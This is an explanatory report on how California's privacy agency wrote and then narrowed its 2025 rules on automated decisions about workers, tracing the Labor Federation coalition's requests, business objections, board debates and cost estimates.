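# The California Labor Federation and California's privacy rules on automated decisions about workers

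## Why did a consumer privacy agency write rules about the workplace?

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) is a 2018 state law that gives Californians rights over the personal information businesses hold about them. Since January 1, 2023, those rights have applied in full to employees, job applicants and independent contractors. From 2023 to 2025, the state's privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, wrote rules under the act on automated decisions, including decisions about hiring, pay and dismissal. The California Labor Federation, the statewide body of unions, wanted the rules to include strong protections for workers. Business groups, legislators and the governor wanted weaker protections, and the agency's board narrowed the rules before adopting them in July 2025.

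### How workers came to count as consumers

The Legislature passed the CCPA unanimously, in part to displace a pending ballot measure, according to *California Privacy Rights Act*, a position paper from CalChamber, the state chamber of commerce. The rights took effect on January 1, 2020. AGORA's *California AB 1170, SEC. 27-28 (CCPA Amendment 2025)* (2025) reproduces the statutory text, which defines a consumer as "a natural person who is a California resident", whether or not that person buys anything. A warehouse worker is therefore a consumer in relation to the company that runs the warehouse, and so is someone who applied for a job there but wasn't hired.

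The act applies only to for-profit businesses that meet at least one of three thresholds. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) puts the first at about $28 million in annual gross revenue. The second is buying, selling or sharing the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year. The third is earning at least half of revenue from selling or sharing such information. The act generally does not cover government agencies or nonprofits, according to the agency's fact sheet on its draft rules.

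For the first three years, an exemption kept most of the new rights from workers. Accounts of its origin differ. CalChamber treats it as part of the 2018 bargain. Next100's *Data Privacy Is Not Just a Consumer Issue* (2020), a commentary from the labor side, describes rights that workers had under the original law until later changes postponed them. The exemption was temporary, but its end date kept moving. In September 2020, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a bill that would have extended it to January 1, 2022 if Proposition 24, that November's privacy initiative, failed. Voters approved Proposition 24, which extended the exemption to January 1, 2023, according to the National Law Review.

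Employers expected another extension of the exemption. Two bills in the 2022 session would have prolonged it or made it permanent, but the session ended on August 31 with neither enacted, according to *California Consumer Privacy Act* (2022), a client note from the law firm Morgan Lewis. So workers gained their rights because the Legislature let the exemption expire, without voting on whether a consumer law suited the workplace. CalChamber still wants the exemption restored, arguing that employers need certainty and that treating employees as consumers can harm both.

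Even before the change, California's Labor Code let employees see payroll records, personnel files and documents they had signed. Morgan Lewis advised that the CCPA appeared to extend this access to location data, biometrics and internet activity, and to add rights to correct and delete information and to stop its sale. The CCPA also let workers limit some uses of "sensitive" information, a category that includes union membership.

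IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that American privacy law generally ignores people in their role as employees because it grew out of consumer protection. California's remains the only comprehensive state privacy law that covers employees, job applicants and contractors, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider.

### What the statute ordered

Proposition 24 also created the agency and required a set of regulations, two of which extend to the workplace. Both requirements are in section 1798.185 of the Civil Code.

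Paragraph (a)(15) requires rules on "access and opt-out rights" for people on whom a business uses automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT), which it says includes profiling. When a person asks how a business used the technology, the business must give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the likely outcome for that person. A separate section defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, and the first aspect listed is "performance at work". The text that voters approved therefore already linked the rules to employment, two years before the exemption for employee data expired.

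Paragraph (a)(14)(B) requires risk assessments from businesses whose use of personal information poses a significant risk to privacy or security. The business must weigh the benefits to itself, the consumer, other stakeholders and the public against the risks to the consumer's rights, "with the goal of restricting or prohibiting the processing" where the risks to privacy outweigh the benefits. On its face, that goal goes further than most privacy rules, which require only disclosure. The paragraph also protects trade secrets from disclosure.

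The provisions' numbers have changed. The drafts that the California Privacy Protection Agency (2023) prepared for its board cite the risk assessment provision as (a)(15) and the ADMT provision as (a)(16). They are now (a)(14) and (a)(15), and the agency uses the new numbers in its published responses to comments on the final rules.

The statute doesn't define ADMT, as the National Law Review pointed out when the first draft appeared, or list the decisions that should trigger the rules. It set a deadline of July 1, 2022 for final regulations, which the agency missed by three years. Business groups complained throughout that the agency was going beyond privacy. Robert Boykin of TechNet, a technology trade group, told IAPP in July 2025 that a privacy agency should stick to privacy obligations and not regulate automated technology and AI broadly. The agency had to write ADMT rules, and profiling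 at work clearly fell within them. But the gaps in the statute let it choose how far beyond that to go, and both sides can cite the statute.

### The vocabulary of the rules

ADMT is software that processes personal information to make decisions about people or, in the earlier drafts, to help make them. The software can be simple. The March 2024 text in AGORA's *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* gives the example of a business that uses spreadsheet formulas to decide which employees to fire. Bernhardt, a labor researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, describes a more complex form of workplace profiling, in which video interview software analyzes an applicant's eye contact, facial expressions and tone of voice to predict whether the person suits the job.

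The ADMT duties apply when a business uses the technology for a significant decision, meaning one in a field the rules list, such as employment or pay. They cover dismissing a warehouse worker because an algorithm found that she had missed her quota, but not using software to assign her a locker.

A retailer that screens job applicants with a scoring tool must first give them a pre-use notice, which could come with the application form. Applicants may then opt out of the tool unless an exception applies. Earlier drafts would also have required a use notice, telling people afterward that an employer had used automated decision-making technology (ADMT) to help reject or demote them.

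The access right applies once the business has used the tool. Many service companies use customer ratings to assess staff, and those ratings can reflect bias about race, gender or accent. A hotel clerk with a poor evaluation could ask how the system produced it and what part it played in the decision about her.

A risk assessment is a document in which the employer weighs privacy risks and benefits. A home care company that wants to follow its aides by GPS would have to write one before it starts. According to a summary by FPF (2025), a privacy think tank, the adopted rules require the company to regularly send the agency information about its assessments. It hands over the full reports only if the agency or the attorney general demands them, and neither step involves the aides being tracked.

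### The regulator and the unions

A five-member board governs the agency. The governor appoints the chair and one other member, and the attorney general, the Senate Rules Committee and the speaker of the Assembly appoint one each, according to the agency's board handbook. Jennifer Urban, a law professor whom Newsom appointed, has chaired the board from the start. The other members in November 2026 were Jill Hamer, Drew Liebert, Alastair Mactaggart and Nicole Ozer, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Meeting Notice & Agenda* (2026). The agency can bring cases before an administrative law judge, and the attorney general can still enforce the act in civil court. Smalley (2026) reported in *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure* that the agency's executive director, Tom Kemp, announced on November 24, 2026 that he was leaving after nearly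 two years. The agency now often calls itself CalPrivacy.

The Federation is much older. It dates its founding to 1901 and belongs to the AFL-CIO, the national federation of unions. It now goes by the California Federation of Labor Unions and, by its own count, has more than 1,300 member unions with 2.3 million members, in fields from construction and retail to health care and entertainment. Its president, Lorena Gonzalez, is the first woman to hold the post. She earlier led the labor council in San Diego and then wrote labor laws as a member of the state Assembly. The Federation usually seeks new protections through bills in the Legislature.

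The CCPA covers only some of the workers the Federation represents, because many are public employees and the act generally does not apply to their employers. It also covers many people who have no union, including the drivers and couriers whom gig platforms treat as contractors.

### Why the unions turned to the agency

Bloomberg Law's *Unions Look to Sway California Privacy Agency on Worker AI Rules* (March 2024) described the unions' attention to the agency as a new lobbying front against the technology industry. The unions had first tried legislation, joining privacy advocates in support of the Workplace Technology Accountability Act, which Assemblymember Ash Kalra introduced in 2022. The bill was still a proposal when the CCPA began covering workers in January 2023. The agency, by contrast, was already required to write rules and was circulating drafts that covered employment.

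On February 26, 2024, the Federation joined 33 other organizations and seven individuals in a letter to the board. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), one of the signers, published it as *Joint Letter to the California Privacy Protection Agency on Worker Protections* (2024). The signers argued that existing law had left employers almost free to choose what to monitor and how to act on it. They also said they did not want to block innovation, and they pointed to technology that had made jobs safer.

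The first problem was secrecy. A truck driver cannot object to GPS tracking if he does not know when it is happening, and a rejected applicant cannot contest a score she has never seen. The signers added that some employers used surveillance to find workers who were trying to organize, and algorithms to search social media for workers who might. Unions therefore had their own interest in disclosure, beyond the welfare of individual workers. Bernhardt gives the example of truck drivers in Seattle who learned that cameras in their cabs used facial recognition and tracked their eye movements. The drivers struck for a day and won the right to cover the cameras.

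The privacy rules could also reach decisions that public debate had mostly missed. The coalition argued that automated hiring gets the attention, but software also determines schedules, pay rates, work pace and discipline. A risk assessment at least obliges the employer to think about a productivity system before switching it on, whereas a warehouse worker with a repetitive strain injury can complain about the pace of work only after the system has caused the injury.

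Proposition 24 rests on the idea that people should control how businesses use their information. A shopper who dislikes a store's practices can usually go elsewhere, but TechEquity's *To the California Privacy Protection Agency*, a companion piece by another of the signers, said that an employee who objected to a monitoring policy had no recourse except to find another job. A right to opt out of the software while keeping the job would have been new. The opt-out is also where the consumer model fits the workplace least well, since an employee who refuses a tool still answers to the manager who chose it.

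The coalition wanted unions to be able to use these rights on workers' behalf. The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, has since argued that one worker's access request yields one explanation, but ten thousand requests about the same system could give a union the facts it needs to bargain over it.

Even rules generous to workers would have covered only part of what labor wanted. Bernhardt's list from January 2023 included a right to bargain over workplace technology, a ban on facial and emotion recognition, and a right for workers to sue. The ADMT mandate concerns access and opt-outs, so the agency could require employers to explain their systems and perhaps to let workers avoid some of them, but not to give workers a say in whether to install them.

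### Timeline

Most of these dates come from the California Privacy Protection Agency's record of the rulemaking, *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. The date of the first ADMT draft comes from Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Administrative Law adopted regulations under California Consumer Privacy Act*, and the account of April 2025 comes from a 2025 opinion piece in CalMatters.

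- February 10, 2023: The agency invites preliminary comments.
- November 27, 2023: The agency publishes its first draft of the ADMT rules, for discussion by the board in December.
- March 2024: A revised draft combines the ADMT and risk assessment rules.
- May 2024: The agency holds three public sessions on the drafts.
- November 22, 2024: The formal proposal opens the official comment period.
- April 2025: Board members press for deep cuts and commit to dropping the provisions on AI training and targeted advertising.
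- May 9, 2025: The agency releases the narrowed text, with comments due by June 2.
- July 24, 2025: The board adopts the rules by a vote of 5–0.
- September 22, 2025: The Office of Administrative Law, which reviews state regulations before they can take effect, approves them.
- January 1, 2026: The rules come into force, and the duty to carry out risk assessments begins.
- January 1, 2027: Businesses that use ADMT for significant decisions must comply with the ADMT rules.

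## What did the unions ask the agency for?

The coalition made its requests in two letters. The first, which CDT published in February 2024, set out three principles but proposed no changes to the wording of the drafts. Its signers wanted the rules to cover every important employment decision, employers to disclose the systems they use, and workers to have as much control over their data as other consumers. The second letter, dated January 9, 2025, responded to the agency's formal proposal of November 2024 with six recommendations, most of them written as edits to the agency's text. WGA (2025), a union of film and television writers, posted the letter and signed it along with 44 other organizations and ten individuals.

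The Federation signed both letters. Neither names a lead author, so the Federation's share of the drafting isn't public. The Federation also sent its own legislative advocate, Ivan Fernandez, to the agency's meetings. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Transcription of Recorded Public Meeting* (2024) lists him among the speakers at the board meeting of March 8, 2024. According to the agency's *Audio Transcription of Recorded Public Comment Session* (2025), he told a hearing on January 14, 2025 that AI was spreading through every workplace, from entertainment to health care, and then went through the six recommendations.

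Annette Bernhardt, who directs the technology and work program at the UC Berkeley Labor Center, had just presented the same six requests in nearly the same words. The center signed both letters, and both cite its research in their footnotes. It probably supplied much of the substance, while the Federation could speak for the state's unions.

By January 2025 the coalition was asking the agency to keep protections already in the proposed rules as well as to add more. The board had voted 4–1 on November 8, 2024 to open formal rulemaking, but even a member who voted yes, Vinhcent Le, expected to narrow the rules. In the meeting transcript (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2024), Le promised to look for a version that worked for businesses and for "the folks from labor who called in". The coalition therefore asked the agency not to weaken the proposed notice and access rights or shorten the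 list of employment decisions. Several of its other requests would have restored provisions from the first draft, which the board had discussed in December 2023.

### The harms behind the requests

The January letter describes seven kinds of harm, from excessive GPS tracking of home care aides to understaffing in hospitals. Perhaps the most serious is injury to warehouse workers from the pace that productivity software sets. The coalition's source for this was a 2021 report on Amazon by Human Impact Partners and the Warehouse Worker Resource Center. Both are advocacy groups, and each signed one of the coalition's letters, so the report is not independent evidence. A separate comment that TechEquity (2025) filed in February provides better support. It cites a news investigation reporting that a Washington State regulator had found Amazon's pace to be injuring workers and breaking the law.

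The coalition argued that biased hiring algorithms can screen out qualified applicants. It cited a 2018 study by Upturn, another signer, but gave no figure for how often this happens. It also blamed scheduling software for erratic shifts, citing academic research from Harvard's Shift Project. But that research is about unstable schedules, which managers can create without software.

The evidence makes the harms believable but doesn't show how common they are. The coalition could fairly reply that nobody can count the effects of systems that employers don't disclose, though the numbers would still be uncertain.

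The signers repeated that their goal was "not to block innovation". Most of their requests were consistent with that goal, since they would have let employers keep using the software on certain conditions. The exception would have let the agency order an employer to stop using it.

### Which tools would count

The definition of ADMT mattered most, because an employer whose software fell outside it would have no obligations to workers under the ADMT rules. The December 2023 draft covered systems that make decisions or "facilitate" human ones. The November 2024 proposal covered technology that executes a decision, replaces human decision-making or "substantially facilitate[s]" it. This narrower wording had already appeared in the March 2024 draft, according to a comparison by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF, 2024). The law-firm blog Workforce Bulletin explained that a tool would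 "substantially facilitate" a decision if a person used its output, such as a score or ranking, as a "key factor" in making it.

Suppose a retailer's software scores job applicants, and a manager reads the scores alongside the résumés before choosing. Under the first draft, the software counted as ADMT because the scores helped the manager decide. Under the November proposal, it counted only if the scores were a key factor, and the retailer would judge whether they were.

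The coalition's main objection was that an employer could exempt itself, and the exemption would stand because nobody else knew about it. If the retailer decided that the scores were just one input among many, it would not have to tell applicants about them. Applicants who had never heard of the scores could not ask to see them or dispute that decision, and the agency would have no reason to look into it. The coalition called this "a self-regulation regime".

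Bruno O'Neal of the California Nurses Association, a union, had raised the same objection ten months earlier, in March 2024. O'Neal told the board that employers would use the phrase to exclude themselves, and that the people affected would have no way to challenge it. When nurses question an algorithm, O'Neal said, hospitals and developers often reply that it is only advisory. The agency kept the wording. Le said in November that the drafts had essentially been frozen since March while the agency waited for formal comments.

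As an alternative, the coalition proposed the definition in the State Administrative Manual, California's rulebook for its own agencies. It covers computational processes that issue a score, classification or recommendation "used to assist or replace human discretionary decisionmaking" and that materially affect people. The word "assist" means the definition would clearly have covered the retailer's scores. The choice was also politically shrewd because the state already used this definition in purchasing guidelines that came out of Governor Newsom's executive order on AI.

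The objection that employers could exempt themselves is strong, because a duty to disclose cannot expose an employer who decides that the duty doesn't apply. But any threshold leaves the first judgment to the employer, and the manual's definition has one too, since the effect on people must be "material". The coalition saw this problem and asked the agency to tie that word to the existing lists of significant decisions and profiling. This would have left employers less room to exempt themselves, because an outsider can establish whether a decision was about hiring, but only the manager knows how much weight they gave to a score.

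Others thought even the narrower wording went too far. Alastair Mactaggart, the board member who voted no in November, argued that it would cover a shop owner who used Excel to work out opening hours. He wanted the opt-out to apply only to decisions that software makes alone, as he said European law does. His approach would have excluded the retailer's scores, because a manager made the final choice. At a February 2025 hearing, Keir Lamont of the Future of Privacy Forum welcomed "substantially facilitate" but called "key factor" too vague for businesses to know which of their tools the rules covered, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Reporter's Transcript of Proceedings* (2025). The coalition feared that employers would exploit the same vagueness.

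### What workers could find out

The law firm Proskauer's *California Takes Steps to Regulate the Use of AI* (2024) told employers that the November proposal would impose "sweeping requirements" on their use of AI in decisions such as hiring and assigning work. The coalition liked the structure of the notice and access rights but asked for three changes.

The proposal required a use notice after certain adverse decisions, such as a dismissal, a demotion or a pay cut. The coalition wanted to add discipline and changes to hours or shifts to that list. A store clerk who lost her Saturday shifts to a scheduling program would then have learned that software had played a part. The coalition also wanted workers to be able to compare their results with other people's. The November text made comparison figures optional, but the coalition wanted to require them, for example by having a business list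 its system's five most common outputs and the share of people who received each. A driver with a safety score of 62 could then have learned, for instance, that most drivers score above 80.

The third change would have let a worker name an authorized agent, such as a union, to request the information. The business could have refused an agent without the worker's signed written permission, so a union would have needed a signature from each worker whose data it wanted to see. The union would have gained no right of its own to information about the system.

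Littler, a law firm for employers, warned in *Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity and More* that all this would place "heavy burdens on many employers". The coalition answered that companies would already have the information for the pre-use notice, and could automate notices and hand them out when people applied or started work.

### Opting out, and what to do about dismissals

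The first draft let people opt out of ADMT that a business used for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The November proposal kept this right but added exceptions, and the coalition argued that the exceptions effectively abolished it for workers.

Three of the exceptions dealt directly with work: one for hiring, one for assigning work and setting pay, and one for profiling people on the job. To use one, an employer had to assert that the tool was necessary for its purpose and evaluate whether it worked as intended without discriminating. The coalition asked the agency to delete all three. It argued that "necessary" was too vague to restrain anyone, and that the proposal's rules on risk assessments already required employers to address discrimination.

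Another exception covered security, fraud prevention and safety. The coalition accepted it in principle but feared that companies would misuse the word "fraud". For instance, when facial recognition software fails to recognize a gig worker, the platform may treat the failure as a fraudulent login and suspend the account. The coalition's edits would have required a business to show that the tool was strictly necessary and proportionate, and to put the details of any accusation in writing.

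The remaining exception let an employer refuse an opt-out if it offered an appeal to a qualified human reviewer who could overturn the decision. The coalition asked the agency to improve the appeal rather than remove the exception. Its proposal borrowed from the European Union's directive on platform work and from Title IX, the federal law against sex discrimination in education. Reviewers would need training and could have no conflict of interest or part in the original decision. Employers could not punish them for overturning it. Workers could bring a representative and would receive written reasons.

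For hiring, firing, discipline and pay, the coalition also wanted a person to examine the case before the decision. Take a warehouse worker whom productivity software flags for dismissal. Under the November proposal, the company could fire her first and then take 45 to 90 days to process her appeal. Under the coalition's version:

- The company would first have to make its own evaluation of her, independent of the software's output.
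- A reviewer with enough time, authority and expertise would have to corroborate the output by other means. If that proved impossible, the company could not rely on it.
- If the company still fired her, it would have to tell her how it had corroborated the output and that she could appeal.
- It would have 14 days to answer the appeal. If the reviewer found that it had infringed her rights, it would have at most another 14 to put that right.

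The coalition justified the short deadline by noting that more than half of Americans live from paycheck to paycheck. To support the earlier review, it cited research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output even when other evidence contradicts it. That research also raises a problem for the coalition's remedy, because a reviewer who has to corroborate a score must first see it, and may defer to it as readily before a dismissal as after one. Requiring an independent evaluation reduces this risk only if the employer takes the requirement seriously.

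Under these edits, employers that had invested in a system would probably have offered the appeal instead of an opt-out, so most workers would have gained a human check on the software but no right to refuse it. The signers wrote that full protection would ultimately need legislation.

### Risk assessments and the power to say no

The last three recommendations concerned risk assessments. The November proposal already listed general kinds of harm, such as economic, physical and psychological harm. The coalition wanted the list to include specific workplace harms, such as lost promotions, injuries from a faster pace and stress from constant surveillance. It also asked the agency to restore a passage from the first draft about harms to constitutional freedoms such as speech and association, and to word it so that it covered interference with collective action and the right to unionize. An employer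 that planned to monitor staff messages would then have had to consider in writing whether this might discourage workers from organizing. Employers would also have had to state their purpose precisely, without phrases such as "to improve our services", and to describe any risks that remained after their safeguards.

The coalition's fifth recommendation was that employers "meaningfully consult" workers and their unions during the assessment and share the result with them. Its example was hotel software that set which rooms housekeepers cleaned and in what order. The software didn't account for where the carts were, so housekeepers could have to push heavy loads much farther and then face penalties for missing their quotas. Engineers at Carnegie Mellon University worked with housekeepers and their union on a redesign intended to reduce the workload. The case shows that workers know things that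 designers miss, although the coalition reported no results from a hotel that had used the new design. Consultation would have been much weaker than bargaining, because an employer could listen to the union and go ahead anyway.

The sixth recommendation would have given the agency a way to challenge a business's assessment. Under the proposed rules, the business decided whether a system's benefits outweighed its risks, and the agency had no clear procedure for disagreeing. The coalition wanted the agency to be able to demand more evidence, hold a hearing and, if the benefits did not outweigh the risks, order the business to restrict or stop the processing.

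The coalition argued that the statute's goal of restricting or prohibiting such processing already required this. The goal supports the request, but the statute does not say who should enforce it. The coalition's wording was also slightly stricter than the law's, because it would have let the agency act against a business even if the benefits and costs were equal. In another letter in June 2025, published by the privacy group EPIC (2025), the coalition wrote that the agency had adopted none of its January recommendations.

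## Why did the board narrow the rules in 2025?

By April 2025, most of the agency's board thought its own proposal went too far. Members worried about lawsuits and costs, and didn't want to conflict with the Legislature, which was considering its own AI bills. The unions thought the board was giving in to pressure from business.

Most of the public comments supported the rules. The agency's general counsel, Philip Laird, told the board on April 4 that it had received 630 submissions, according to a transcript from the California Privacy Protection Agency (2025). About 430 came from what staff believed was a letter-writing campaign by consumers in support of the ADMT rules. Industry sent about 165 and civil society groups sent 13. But Alastair Mactaggart, the rules' main critic on the board, was more impressed by the detailed legal arguments in the industry comments.

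### The case that the agency had overreached

CalChamber (2025) made the business case in a comment dated February 18. It objected that the agency had gone beyond access and opt-out rights and produced more than 45 pages on ADMT, covering bias, explainability and model training. It compared these duties to those in the European Union's AI Act and Colorado's AI law, which regulate a technology rather than the use of personal information. It also pointed out that the draft regulated AI separately from ADMT in several places, although Proposition 24 never mentions AI.

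CalChamber also objected to the definition of ADMT, arguing that a decision isn't automated if a manager can overturn the software's choice. Another commenter, in a file published by the California Privacy Protection Agency, argued that "automated decisionmaking" was a term of art from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. Under the GDPR, the term means a decision based solely on automated processing.

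Mactaggart, who helped write Proposition 24, weakened this argument when he told the board that the drafters had taken the language from the GDPR but deliberately left out "solely" to avoid a huge loophole. He said he now wished they had kept the word. His account suggests that the agency could lawfully cover tools that only assist a manager, and that narrowing the definition was a policy choice.

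CalChamber's boldest claim was that the statute created no separate right to opt out of ADMT. In its view, the agency could only explain how existing rights, such as the right to stop the sale of personal information, applied when a business used the technology. That reading is hard to reconcile with the statute, which requires rules on opt-out rights for ADMT. As a fallback, CalChamber proposed allowing opt-outs from significant decisions, including employment decisions, made without human involvement.

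The complaint about duplication had more merit. In May 2024, California's civil rights regulator had proposed its own rules on employment discrimination by automated systems, so two agencies could have ended up testing the same hiring tool for bias. But the overlap was only partial, because a ban on discrimination doesn't require an employer to tell a store clerk that software set her pay.

CalChamber also listed AI bills that the Legislature had abandoned or Governor Newsom had vetoed, including AB 1651, the workplace surveillance bill that the unions had supported in 2022. It objected that five unelected board members were adopting policies that elected representatives had declined to enact. According to the unions' later open letter, eighteen state legislators made a similar complaint in February and demanded that the agency redraft all its regulations. The worry is reasonable for AI policy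 in general, but the voters had ordered the agency to write ADMT rules, and a bill's failure in the Legislature does not cancel that order.

### What the rules would cost

The agency had commissioned a formal economic assessment of the whole package, which included cybersecurity audits. The assessment estimated compliance costs for California businesses and forecast the effects on jobs, investment and output in the state. At the April meeting, Mactaggart quoted its estimates of early losses: $3.5 billion in costs, 98,000 jobs and $31 billion in investment.

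CalChamber wrote that the agency had drastically underestimated the costs, and Mactaggart complained that the assessment ignored costs outside California. Another board member, Jeffrey Worthe, doubted that the forecasts were precise enough to use. He cited a letter from the state's Department of Finance in which projected revenue was down $2.7 billion at first but up $6.1 billion by 2036. He also recalled estimates for the state's total output that ran from a $30 billion loss to a $280 billion gain, and said a range that wide was useless.

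The revenue figures are for different years, a loss early on and a gain later, and the output figures probably are too. If so, the spread was less strange than Worthe suggested, though a forecast of large gains a decade away deserves some doubt. Mactaggart quoted only the losses.

The headline cost is also a poor measure of the cost of the protections the unions wanted. Mactaggart himself attributed much of it to the cybersecurity rules. The cost to employers of telling applicants about a scoring tool would have been only one part of the total.

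### The meeting of April 4

The latest draft that staff brought to the April meeting made relatively minor substantive changes and postponed some deadlines, according to Privacy World's *The Future for California's Latest Generation of Privacy Regulations Is Uncertain* (2025). Staff also asked for direction on six issues and presented possible alternatives for each. Four of the five board members attended, with Brandie Nonnecke absent. The new executive director, Tom Kemp, had been in the job for two days.

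Mactaggart opened with a warning that if the board passed the rules, "we'll be sued repeatedly and by many parties". He listed six likely legal challenges. Two concerned advertising and one concerned cybersecurity audits. The other three could have affected the protections for workers:

- Risk assessments would force businesses to speak, in breach of the First Amendment.
- Pre-use notices would do the same.
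- The ADMT rules would rest on an unconstitutional delegation of power, because the statute said so little about the subject.

He also feared that the rules would help people in Washington who wanted federal law to override California's privacy act. He moved that staff write a public report on the legal risks and that the agency pause work on the rules in the meantime.

Urban and Laird replied that staff had considered these risks throughout and had repeatedly given the board confidential legal advice. Urban added that dropping ADMT entirely would create a new legal risk, because the statute required rules on it. Worthe wanted to drop it. He doubted that voters in 2020 had meant the agency to regulate AI and thought it would be easier to tighten rules later than to loosen them. He suggested that the board first review the possible cuts and then assess the risk in what remained. Mactaggart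 agreed to wait.

Staff offered three definitions of ADMT. One followed the broad state definition that the unions' coalition had proposed. Another drew on the GDPR and Colorado's privacy rules and excluded tools when a person was meaningfully involved. The narrowest covered only significant decisions that software made without human oversight. Laird said the middle option would leave the Legislature room to cover more technologies. Urban supported it, and Worthe liked its tighter scope.

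The board spent much of the morning on advertising. Mactaggart argued that a person who never saw a hospital's advertisement might claim that the hospital had denied her an opportunity. Urban thought Mactaggart had misread how the draft worked, but Worthe and Drew Liebert, the fourth member present, wanted to settle the matter. So the board made some of the cuts that followed in response to advertisers' complaints, and those cuts had little to do with work.

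The board told staff to narrow the definition of ADMT and to remove behavioral advertising and some categories of significant decision, IAPP reported. It also wanted simpler reporting of risk assessments, according to Mondaq. Urban remained unimpressed by the threat of lawsuits and told the meeting that its own discussion was "inviting litigation", whether or not anyone had a good claim.

### Letters from the unions and the governor

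On April 15, the Federation and 27 other organizations sent the board an open letter, which EPIC (2025) posted. The signers urged the agency to finish the rules "without interference and undue influence". They said the legislators who demanded that the agency start again had misunderstood its authority. They also objected to the January removal of board member Vinhcent Le, whom they called a champion of consumers and workers.

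The signers' best argument was that many groups that advised deferring to the Legislature were also opposing bills on automated decisions there. If so, those groups cared more about avoiding regulation than about who should regulate the technology. But the signers named no companies or bills, and a business can sincerely object to both an agency's authority and a bill's contents. The signers also called the pressure an "anti-democratic assault", a strong description of public comments and a letter from elected officials.

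About a week later, Newsom agreed with critics that the rules overstepped the agency's authority and supported the proposal to cut them back, according to LAist's *California regulator weakens AI rules*, a republished CalMatters report. He wrote that the agency could meet its obligations under Proposition 24 "without venturing into areas beyond its mandate". The board had already ordered the main cuts before he wrote, though his view was bound to matter because his appointees sit on the board.

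### What the May draft took out

The board voted 5–0 on May 1 to seek further comment on the revised draft, according to Privacy Daily's *Calif. Privacy Agency Provides 'More Time to Digest' Revised ADMT Draft* (2025).

The table compares the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) with the changes listed in the agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*. The agency made no substantive changes after May, so the right-hand column also describes the rules it adopted.

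| Subject | November 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ADMT definition | Technology that executes a decision, replaces human decision-making or substantially facilitates it | Only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making |
| Significant decisions | Included employment, insurance, criminal justice, essential goods and "access to" services | Employment stays; the other four go, and advertising is expressly excluded |
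| Training of ADMT | Required a pre-use notice, an opt-out and a risk assessment if the tool was capable of certain uses | Requires only a risk assessment, and only if the business intends such a use |
| Behavioral advertising | Profiling for it triggered ADMT duties and a risk assessment | No longer triggers either |
| Use notice | Due within 15 business days of certain adverse decisions, such as a dismissal | Deleted |
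| Conditions on opt-out exceptions | Separate tests for security, human appeals, hiring, work and pay, and profiling | Security and profiling exceptions go; the agency rewrites the tests for the rest |
| Risk assessment contents | Included data quality, evaluation of ADMT and how safeguards address each harm | These items go, as does the abridged copy for the agency |
| Ban on processing | Prohibited processing if privacy risks outweighed benefits | Becomes a statement of the assessment's goal, in the statute's words |

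Under the new definition, a tool falls outside the ADMT rules if there is human involvement, meaning that the employer's reviewer knows how to interpret the tool's output, considers other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. The change went further than rejecting the coalition's request, because even the November wording had covered scores that a manager used as a key factor.

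The agency also dropped workplace profiling from the ADMT rules. Under the November proposal, an employer that systematically monitored staff to evaluate them would have had to give them notice and access rights even if the monitoring led to no significant decision. The May draft required only a risk assessment, and only for some of this monitoring.

The agency removed the security exception, which the coalition had feared companies would misuse to refuse opt-outs. This may have helped workers slightly, but the agency also said that businesses could withhold trade secrets and certain security information from notices and responses to access requests.

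The draft no longer used the term "artificial intelligence". IAPP reported that board members wanted to leave the Legislature room to write a broader AI law. One commenter worried that a company could escape the rules by calling its software AI. The California Privacy Protection Agency replied that any technology that meets the definition of automated decision-making technology (ADMT) is covered, whatever it is called.

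Urban praised the staff's work but told the meeting that the changes moved "in favor of businesses further than the board's guidance in early April". She added that the agency had "really cut to the bone" of what the statute required. Nonnecke had a narrower concern that if industry defined what a good risk assessment looked like, companies might be "writing the exam by which they're graded". Both still voted to send the draft out.

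The projected savings were large, although the published figures don't all measure the same thing. IAPP reported that direct costs would fall by 64%. It gave the new total as $1.24 million, which is almost certainly a slip for $1.24 billion, since a 64% cut from the original $3.5 billion leaves roughly that amount. LAist reported that first-year costs would fall from $834 million to $143 million, and that 90% of the businesses originally covered would no longer have to comply. LAist's figures probably refer to the ADMT rules alone.

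By July the comparison covered ten years, with direct costs falling from more than $10 billion to about $4.8 billion. These totals are less certain because they come from Citizen Portal's *CPPA adopts automated‑decision and cybersecurity audit rules after contentious public comment*, a summary written by AI, rather than from the agency's own analysis.

### What moved the board

The governor's letter came after the April meeting, so it could not have caused the board's retreat. The industry comments and the legislators' letter came before that meeting, and board members repeated their arguments there. Mactaggart cited what he called a wall of credible comments from industry, and Worthe talked about slow job growth in California. Urban believed the agency had the authority it claimed, but said nobody on the board wanted to conflict with the wider work on AI in the state.

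The effect of the change in the board's membership is harder to judge. Le, who had led the drafting of the rules, was removed before the board discussed the comments. He might have resisted some of the cuts. But he too had expected to narrow the proposal, so his removal probably had more effect on the extent of the cuts than on the decision to make them.

The agency also had only one year from November 2024 to finish the rules, or it would have to start again (National Law Review, *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business*, 2025). This gave members who wanted some protection in place a reason to accept a weaker text rather than have another long argument.

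Kara Williams, an advocate at EPIC, told CalMatters that each draft was weaker than the last and that the changes seemed to track pressure from technology companies and trade groups. The timing fits her account, but it also fits Worthe's, in which the board asked for comments, learned from them that it had gone too far and changed course. Public comment is meant to influence regulators, so industry influence alone doesn't show that anyone acted improperly.

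The extra cuts that Urban noticed in May are a stronger hint that Newsom's letter influenced the rules. Staff made them during the weeks when the letter arrived, and they went beyond what the board had requested. But the public account of the May meeting doesn't show that staff acted on the letter, and they may instead have read the board's instructions broadly.

### The vote in July

The Entertainment Software Association, which represents video game companies, welcomed "significant improvements" in the narrower text but wanted further changes to the cybersecurity and risk assessment rules. The unions' coalition wanted the lost protections restored. The agency decided against further substantive changes.

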